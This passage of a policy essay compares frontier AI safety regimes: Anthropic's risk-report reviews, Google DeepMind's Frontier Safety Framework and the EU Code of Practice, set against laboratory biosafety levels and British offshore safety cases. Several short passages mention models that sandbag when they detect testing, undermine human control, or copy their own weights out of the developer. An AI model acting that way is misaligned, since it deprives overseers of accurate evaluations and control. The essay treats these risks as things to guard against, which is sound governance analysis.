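No compulsory review appears to have taken place by early December. METR did much of the work such a review would involve, but on a report that Anthropic had written before declaring the threshold met. The Trust had not asked for a review of that report, and Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least ask for one next time.

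The next report is due by about mid-February 2027, and the review rule has a gap. In July Anthropic made the threshold depend partly on the company's expected pace, but the review clause still applies only if a report covers a *model* that Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold. If Anthropic keeps its view of Mythos 5.2 and has no stronger model to cover, it could argue that no review is due. That would be a poor reading of a rule meant for this situation, and the Trust could request a review anyway. Even if Anthropic sends the report to reviewers promptly, their comments may not appear until March, about four months after it told investors that it had met the threshold.

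## Mixed designs at Google DeepMind and in the EU Code of Practice

In its risk reports, Anthropic now justifies its security and deployment safeguards together. Google DeepMind handles them separately: it sets a security level in advance for each capability threshold, but decides which deployment safeguards are enough only once it has a model to assess. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar split and gives a public authority access to the developer's argument that its safeguards are enough.

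### Google's critical capability levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, is built around "critical capability levels". To find one, staff map the foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the least ability a model would need for each. The company recommends a security level for every threshold, numbered to match RAND's scale. (In the table, ML R&D is research on machine learning.)

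| Level | What the model can do | Security | Google's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be skilled thieves |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Defenders can adapt, so more security is probably not worth the cost to innovation |
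| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | Harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| ML R&D acceleration 1 | Has already sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, but would lack the systems built around this one |
| ML R&D automation 1 | Do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing could soon have far more capable models |

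Google introduced Level 2+ in April. It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples are background checks, searches of training data for signs of tampering, and round-the-clock incident response.

Google also added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, though it doesn't quantify either term. One covers CBRN weapons. Another covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Google assesses the remaining risk from a model at a tracked level, but doesn't require a safety case or recommend a particular security level.

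### Biological uplift through both branches

Suppose Google trains a model that knows a lot about pathogens. Before releasing it outside the company, staff run "early warning evaluations", which test for kinds of help that could lead to an attack. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, so that a model is unlikely to cross the critical level unnoticed between assessments. If the model reaches the alert threshold, staff look more closely, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. If they decide the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. Moving it makes sense when a test was too easy, but it also lets the company dismiss a warning it finds inconvenient.

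For a model that reaches CBRN uplift level 1, Google recommends security level 2+. It acknowledges that a leak could be very damaging because some CBRN weapons are hard to defend against. But it expects the model to help mainly people with modest resources, who probably couldn't carry out a theft at the level of RAND's third group of attackers, which consists of cybercrime syndicates and insiders.

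This assumes that the thief also builds the weapon. A syndicate could steal the weights and sell them, or a disgruntled employee could publish them. The additions in 2+ partly answer this objection, since they target such people. However, Google leaves measures "designed to prevent unilateral access" to level 3, and preventing any employee from reaching the weights alone is among the more obvious defences against insiders. Anthropic required a second person's approval when it introduced ASL-3 security for the same kind of danger. Google's recommended level therefore looks low for biology.

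On the deployment side, staff build safeguards, attack them, improve them and estimate the remaining risk, with no fixed list to follow. They consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other companies' public models already offer. Because the model has reached a critical level, they must also write a safety case. The model can't go to outside users until an "appropriate governance function" decides that the risk is acceptable.

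Google doesn't name this governance function. Its three-sentence governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the higher security level and the tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and objects that Google still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

The security level is less fixed than the table suggests. Google may accept weaker security if it judges its current measures adequate, for example because they match what other companies apply to similar models. If every company justified weaker security this way, they could all settle at a level that none of them would have recommended. Google may also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

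### What Google decided about Gemini

A Google model came close to the biological threshold in August 2025. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google judged that the model's knowledge of some stages of CBRN attacks was enough to reach the alert threshold. Google had not established that the model had reached the critical level, but it added safeguards as a precaution.

That November it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level either. The model gave accurate and occasionally usable information, but its instructions were generally not new or complete enough to help the attackers in Google's scenarios. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, staff had built these scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement, and considered the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain".

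Because of that finding, the framework required neither the recommended security level nor a safety case for biology. Google could still apply both voluntarily. The finding rested on estimates of harm that Google had little confidence in.

Google handled its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, more cautiously. On 30 September 2026 it withheld the model from the public for the time being and gave access only to a restricted group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is an example of a safeguard that depends on how a company deploys a model. The risk of misuse is different when a few vetted organisations can send questions than when a billion people can, even though the weights are the same.

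Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes separate tests of the safeguards for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm, including how well each set resists jailbreaks. Google also examined whether the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. In its assessment of AI research, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although AI was automating some parts of the work. A finding of substantial acceleration would have triggered the recommendation for level 3 security.

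The report's chapter on mitigations has headings for training, safeguards in use, account monitoring, control of the AI itself and trusted access, but none for protecting the weights. Google has good reason to keep some details of its security private. As a result, though, outsiders may find it harder to check the safeguards Google specified in advance than the ones it left to argument, when the specified ones should be easier to check.

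### The EU's version

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) begins with a single trigger, the AI Act's presumption that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

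This avoids some of California's trouble with SB 53, whose threshold is ten times higher. If developers learn to build dangerous models even below the European threshold, the Commission can designate those models individually or change the threshold without a new law. Designation still requires someone to notice the model and judge what it can do.

A developer covered by the Act doesn't have to sign the Code. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that developers may show compliance in other ways, and that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even for developers that sign, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that they have obeyed the law.

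For weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, signatories must define their own measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They describe in general terms what safeguards each tier will need, and estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. They also set criteria for acceptable risk and explain why meeting them would make the risk acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, they must add safeguards and assess it again before going ahead.

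The duty to plan for a tier nobody has reached is useful. OpenAI had no safeguard standard for its Critical tier when Astra reached it, only a promise to halt. It is debatable whether such a promise would count as a description of the safeguards, since the Code asks only for a "high-level" description. Developers can also borrow much of their wording from a template, METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which anyone may copy. This saves small companies a lot of work, but weak reasoning in a popular template could end up in many frameworks.

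Each developer states a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state, and must take account of what the developer's models can do now and will probably be able to do later. An appendix lists measures by objective. To protect stored weights, for example, the developer encrypts them and keeps a register of every device that holds a copy. To deal with insiders, it runs background checks on people who could access the weights and uses sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out.

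A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This seems a sensible compromise, because a company with unusual computer systems doesn't have to install a control that makes no sense there, but must say what it did instead and what that achieves. The Code's opening principles also treat more efficient ways of getting equal or better results as advances that others might adopt.

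The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) set RAND's SL3 or an equivalent as the minimum security goal. The final text specifies the kinds of attacker but no RAND level, so two companies can both say that they protect against insiders and mean quite different things.

The Code gives developers even more choice over deployment safeguards. These must be appropriate and sufficiently robust against people trying to defeat them, given how the developer releases the model. The Code suggests filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and releasing it gradually, but requires none of these for every model.

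The developer puts all of this into a model report for the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the report is due before the model goes on the market. The full version may follow up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and the developer provides an interim report. The developer must explain why the risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. Buhl and colleagues ask for much the same when they require a safety case to state its scope.

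### Who can reject a model report?

No official has to approve a report before the model goes on sale, so a developer with a weak argument can release the model and wait for an objection. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. It can also have a model taken off the market.

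*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore owe €3 billion. SB 53's fines are far smaller. More importantly, the Commission can conclude that a developer's framework was itself inadequate, which California cannot do under SB 53.

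The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, the part of the Act that the safety chapter addresses. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. By early December the Commission did not appear to have publicly rejected a model report, fined a developer of a general-purpose model or taken such a model off the market.

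It is too early to conclude much from that, but capacity may be a problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is probably enough people to read the reports of a handful of companies, but it may not be enough to repeat their tests. METR needed 11 weeks and access to staff to study one question at one company.

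The AI Office also has to find out when something goes wrong. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. He urged the office to use its powers, which took effect shortly after the attack, more actively.

### Why fix security and argue deployment?

Google's explanation is that deployment safeguards need more repeated adjustment and depend more on the capability in question. Security experts can also rank attackers by ability without knowing much about what they want to steal. Weights are files, so a criminal gang that can break into a server can copy the weights of a biology model as easily as those of a chess program, and the same encryption and access rules protect both. But a classifier that recognises questions about growing viruses won't stop someone from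 using a model to find software flaws.

The table fits this explanation well. Google recommends the same 2+ for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but tests Argon's safeguards against cyber misuse and biological misuse separately. OpenAI made a similar division for its High tier.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules influenced one another. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation two months after the Code named that danger. Several measures in 2+ also resemble items in the Code's appendix.

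A more serious difficulty is that someone still has to choose which attackers the developer must stop, and that choice depends heavily on the model, even if attackers can be ranked without looking at it. Google justifies each security level by considering who would benefit from a theft, how well society could defend itself and how much stronger security would slow research. For cyber abilities, it makes a two-sentence risk argument before the model exists. It accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, then recommends a level that isn't designed to stop them.

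A security level also doesn't specify exactly what an engineer should install. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of measures, and expects the measures for each level to change substantially. Someone therefore has to argue that the current measures would stop the attackers in question, and RAND's own experts disagreed about that for the higher levels. A company can also change a level it fixed in advance, as Anthropic did with its late change on insiders.

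Attackers also become more capable as models improve. A gang with a good hacking model may be able to do what once took a state agency, so a ranking of attackers by type of organisation will slowly go out of date. The attacker may also be the model itself. Google applies RAND's levels to models that might copy themselves out of the company, though it admits in a footnote that RAND did not design its framework for this case. Here the attacker's skill is the model's own skill, so security depends on the model just as deployment does.

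Some deployment safeguards could be fixed in advance, without knowing much about the model. One is the rule that classifiers must run on all outside traffic, which Anthropic failed to apply to its contractor chats. Developers would still need to test how well the classifiers work on each model.

A better reason for fixing security early is that a company can't undo a theft of model weights. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can retrain a classifier, close accounts or withdraw the model, but none of this helps once someone has copied the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of a serious classifier failure that takes ten days to repair, and a 1% chance of a theft that leaves an unguarded copy in use for two years. The expected exposure is 2 days from the classifier failure and 7.3 days from the theft, although the theft is twenty times less likely.

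On this view, developers can reasonably learn about deployment partly by releasing a model to a small group and watching what happens, as Google could with Argon. This works less well for a danger such as a pandemic, because one success during those ten days could be enough to start one. Security has no such trial period, so the required level should include a generous margin. Google's misuse levels don't seem to include one. Google treats the cost of higher security as a reason to stop at 2+ for cyber abilities and manipulation, and for biology it relies on thieves being less capable than they might turn out to be.

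## Biosafety levels and offshore safety cases

Both designs are older than frontier AI. American laboratories have followed a national biosafety manual since 1984, and Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the manual's tiers of fixed safeguards. Since the 1990s, oil companies in British waters have needed an accepted safety case for every platform, which is a structured argument about its risks. Each system has borrowed something from the other design.

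### What each biosafety level requires

*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the current manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), sets out four levels, each of which includes everything in the levels below. The table uses the outline in ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021). A biosafety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure that keeps airborne droplets away from the person working at it.

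| Level | Agents it suits | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood microbes that don't consistently make healthy adults ill | Gloves, hand-washing, no food, clean work surfaces |
| BSL-2 | Agents of human disease that pose a moderate risk | Limited access, and a cabinet for anything that might splash or produce an aerosol |
| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | A cabinet for all work with live agents, two self-closing doors, air that flows inward |
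| BSL-4 | Agents of often fatal disease with no vaccine or treatment | Air-supplied full-body suits, airlocks, sealed walls, a shower on the way out |

An inspector can check much of this by counting doors and measuring airflow. Few of Anthropic's ASL-3 requirements were as easy to check. BSL-4 also covers relatives of the deadliest agents when nobody knows how easily they spread, so its definition includes precautionary activation.

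CDC describes the manual as advisory. NIH has separate guidelines for genetic engineering, with four matching levels, and institutions that receive NIH funding must follow those guidelines.

### Why the microbe doesn't settle the level

NIH sorts agents into four risk groups by how badly they harm a healthy adult and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. According to *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment*, laboratories have traditionally matched the biosafety level to the risk group, handling a Risk Group 2 agent at level 2, but are increasingly abandoning this method.

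Under NIH's guidelines, an agent's risk group is only the starting point for choosing a biosafety level. The scientist also considers factors such as the quantity of the agent, how it spreads and what staff will do with it, and may choose a higher or lower level than the risk group suggests. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process". For genetic engineering experiments that need its approval, the institution's biosafety committee must agree to the level.

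HIV can call for three different arrangements:

- Staff handle blood samples at level 2.
- To grow the virus in research quantities or concentrate it, they use a level 2 laboratory with level 3 practices and equipment.
- Work with industrial volumes of concentrated virus requires a level 3 laboratory.

The biosafety level for anthrax can change partway through a task. *Section VIII—Agent Summary Statements*, a chapter of the CDC manual, recommends BSL-2 for the first culture from a patient's sample, then BSL-3 practices as soon as anyone suspects anthrax. The chapter also warns laboratories not to substitute its recommendations for their own assessment, because the recommendations cannot account for factors such as sample size or a drug-resistant strain.

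A biosafety level therefore applies to a piece of work. Anthropic assigned its safety levels to models, with exemptions for some vetted users. A closer copy of the laboratory system would set different safeguards for the same model depending on whether it was used as a public chatbot, a tool for selected biologists or an agent with access to the developer's own servers. Google did something similar when it restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, but it had no list of the safeguards each use required.

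Scientists still disagree about which biosafety level some work needs. The bacteria that cause scrub typhus and murine typhus belong to Risk Group 3, and all infectious work with them usually requires BSL-3. *Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections* reviews cases in which laboratory staff caught these diseases and argues that the blanket requirement is too strict. It proposes that staff could start cultures from small amounts of dilute material in a cabinet at BSL-2, with BSL-3 protective equipment where necessary. US guidance allows BSL-2 only for procedures that don't grow the bacteria.

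The two sides mostly disagree about how dangerous one step of the work is, and records of past infections can help settle the question. AI developers who disagree about whether a biological safeguard is excessive have hardly any comparable records.

Four levels have also proved too coarse for some work. The NIH guidelines include a "Biosafety Level 3 Enhanced" for influenza viruses in Risk Group 3.

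### When nobody knows what the sample contains

In autumn 2024, US hospitals treated a patient with Lassa fever, a viral haemorrhagic fever found in West Africa. Laboratories normally grow the virus only at BSL-4, but nobody suspected it at first, so the patient's samples went to ordinary clinical laboratories. Cornish (2025), in *BMBL 6th Edition Updates*, reports that investigators identified 34 contacts at six laboratories. They classed 23 as high-risk, based on each person's tasks and protective equipment, and kept them off work for 21 days. Of all 180 contacts, including hospital staff, five developed possible symptoms, and all five tested negative.

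This is the error labelled *s* in the earlier formulas. The safeguards for Lassa virus may have been excellent, but nobody knew they applied. Cornish recommends that staff take standard precautions with every sample, whether or not they suspect an infection. This makes a failure to identify Lassa virus less dangerous, though it doesn't help anyone identify it. An AI developer could similarly apply its cheaper safeguards to every model, including those its tests place in a low tier.

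A correct list also fails if people don't follow it. In 2021, clinical laboratories sent the government 103 reports of possible releases of tightly controlled pathogens and toxins, involving 551 exposures. All but one concerned work outside a cabinet or other primary containment. According to Cornish, the causes included staff not following their training. Anthropic had a similar lapse when it left its biological weapons classifiers off for contractors' chats.

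Newly created organisms are a harder problem because no manual can list them in advance. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which was open until October, would bar local committees from approving work on a new or emerging agent missing from the manual until NIH had decided the minimum level. NIH also asks whether risk groups remain a useful baseline, particularly for genetically modified agents.

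The draft would require each committee to include at least two members from outside the institution and bar members from reviewing projects in which they have a stake. At Anthropic, by contrast, two executives approve the risk reports on models the company sells.

A new frontier model is more like a newly designed organism than like anthrax. For such organisms, NIH would have the scientists describe the planned work and argue for a biosafety level, which an official could reject. Britain already regulates offshore oil platforms in much the same way.

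### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, a fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a large oil platform in the North Sea. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts the death toll at 167. Until the fire, the authorities had applied one rigid set of regulations to every installation and enforced it by inspection, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991).

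The judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, which made 106 recommendations. The first was that each operator should have to submit a safety case for each of its installations (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). The government accepted Cullen's recommendations in full (Hansard, 1996). The new regulations took effect in May 1993, and operators finished implementing them in November 1995.

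Peter Wilkinson, who helped HSE develop the new system, points out in a reply to an American critic that Cullen did not want to abolish detailed rules (Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*). Cullen thought both kinds of rule were necessary, and Britain and Australia have both.

The trigger is very simple. Any company that wants to operate an offshore installation needs a safety case, whatever the installation's size or output. In the earlier formulas, *c* is close to 1. Parliament could use such a wide trigger because oil platforms, unlike AI models, are few, expensive and very hard to hide.

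In the safety case, the operator must identify the hazards on the platform, show how it will control the risks and demonstrate that it can operate safely. The general standard in British law is to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means that a company must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fireproof wall would reduce the chance of a fire that kills 50 people from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 over a platform's life. The wall would save 0.05 lives on average, worth £100,000 at £2 million per life. A company that simply weighed costs against benefits would pay no more than that, but under the British standard it might have to pay several times as much. The standard gives no exact multiple, but Wilkinson notes that judges had been interpreting the phrase for many years before Piper Alpha.

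HSE can refuse to accept a safety case. Baily's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (1996) explains that Cullen wanted acceptance before operations begin, so a company with a poor argument has to improve it before starting work. The AI laws in California, New York and the European Union give no official this power before a model's release.

### Did safety cases make platforms safer?

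The best evidence is about what companies learned. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the regulations had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Views were more mixed on whether safety culture had improved, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, an academic assessment, calls the regulations a major step in the right direction but points to gaps, including difficulty estimating risk numerically.

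It is much harder to show that safety cases prevented accidents. Disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha are so rare that even a long period without one proves little. Suppose Britain would have one every 25 years on average without safety cases, and safety cases halve that rate. The chance of 30 years without a disaster would then be 55%, compared with 30% if safety cases made no difference.

Ordinary injuries are common enough to count, but a platform with few falls and cuts can still be at high risk of an explosion. Gas leaks should be a better guide, since they happen more often than explosions and can cause them. But the HSE statistics that Wilkinson cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the new system started, so they don't show how common leaks were before it. Even a clear drop in leaks would be hard to attribute to the new system, because oil companies would probably have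 spent more on safety after Piper Alpha without it.

### Paper safety and confirmation bias

The most damaging example for safety cases comes from military aviation. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the review treated the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and described a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

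The Nimrod had been flying for more than thirty years, so the people preparing its safety case assumed it was safe and completed the paperwork to support that conclusion. An AI company that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe could easily make the same mistake with its next one.

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson described a more general form of this problem in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. Leveson has also suggested that the regulator may start to think like the people presenting the evidence. If so, *r* is lowest for the mistakes that the developer could not see.

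Defenders of safety cases have given several replies:

- Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a danger, and says this is why Britain and Australia put so much emphasis on a regulator who rigorously challenges each case. He thinks Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod, whose safety case he calls seriously flawed, and neglected the regulator's role.
- Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, reject some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project. But they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. They add that hardly anyone has shown whether most other safety activities work either.
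- In a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, one participant argued that confirmation bias affects every kind of regulation. Peter Ladkin, in the same discussion in 2014, asked why it did not cripple civil aviation, where the US regulator lets selected engineers approve designs on its behalf.

Ladkin's example has looked weaker since two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Congressional investigators later criticised the regulator for delegating too much of its work to Boeing employees.

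Wilkinson's reply is the strongest, though he is hardly neutral, because he spent ten years at HSE's offshore division before helping to design Australia's regulator. He defends safety cases that a capable outsider can reject. METR challenged Anthropic's first risk report much as such an outsider would, but had no power to stop anything.

Wilkinson also objected to Leveson's claim that offshore oil had suffered "much higher accident rates" under safety cases. Leveson gave no source for the claim, and Wilkinson says the published North Sea data don't support it. But those data are also too limited to establish the opposite.

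Leveson compared safety cases with the detailed rules for American nuclear submarines. Wilkinson answered that one navy with a few classes of submarine can use a single set of rules, whereas oil platforms differ in design, equipment and owner. Frontier AI is somewhere in between, because the leading models are fairly alike but change quickly.

### Where the comparisons with AI break down

A laboratory usually knows which microbe it is working with and, from decades of experience, what that microbe can do. A developer has to test a new model to discover its abilities, and the model, unlike a microbe, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

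Offshore engineers also have stronger evidence for their arguments than AI developers do. They know how gas burns and how much pressure a pipe can take, and they can test a valve before relying on it. When Anthropic argues that its classifiers will withstand attack, it has to predict what inventive people will try next. Biosafety levels mainly guard against accidents, not against people trying to defeat the safeguards. Laboratories also don't offer their pathogens to millions of customers, so the levels contain little that resembles deployment safeguards.

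Biosafety levels and offshore safety cases both benefit from slow change. The last two editions of the biosafety manual came out in 2009 and 2020, according to ABSA International. The 2020 edition moved most handling of samples contaminated with the bacterium that causes melioidosis up to BSL-3, and biologists had eleven years to gather evidence for such changes. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months. An oil platform can operate for decades, so its operator can keep improving one safety case, while an AI developer may have to start on the next model's case before anyone has finished checking the last.

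Britain also had experienced inspectors. HSE took over offshore safety only after Piper Alpha, but it had been formed partly from a factory inspectorate dating from 1833. The EU's AI Office has only just begun to enforce its rules. Wilkinson believes that the quality, status and pay of British and Australian offshore regulators have been somewhat higher than those of their American counterparts. An AI regulator that wanted to follow the British and Australian example would have to compete for staff with the companies it supervised.

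Finally, an oil company that makes a poor safety case may lose its own workers and an expensive platform. If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, the developer's servers would be undamaged, and nearly all the victims would be people with no connection to the company.
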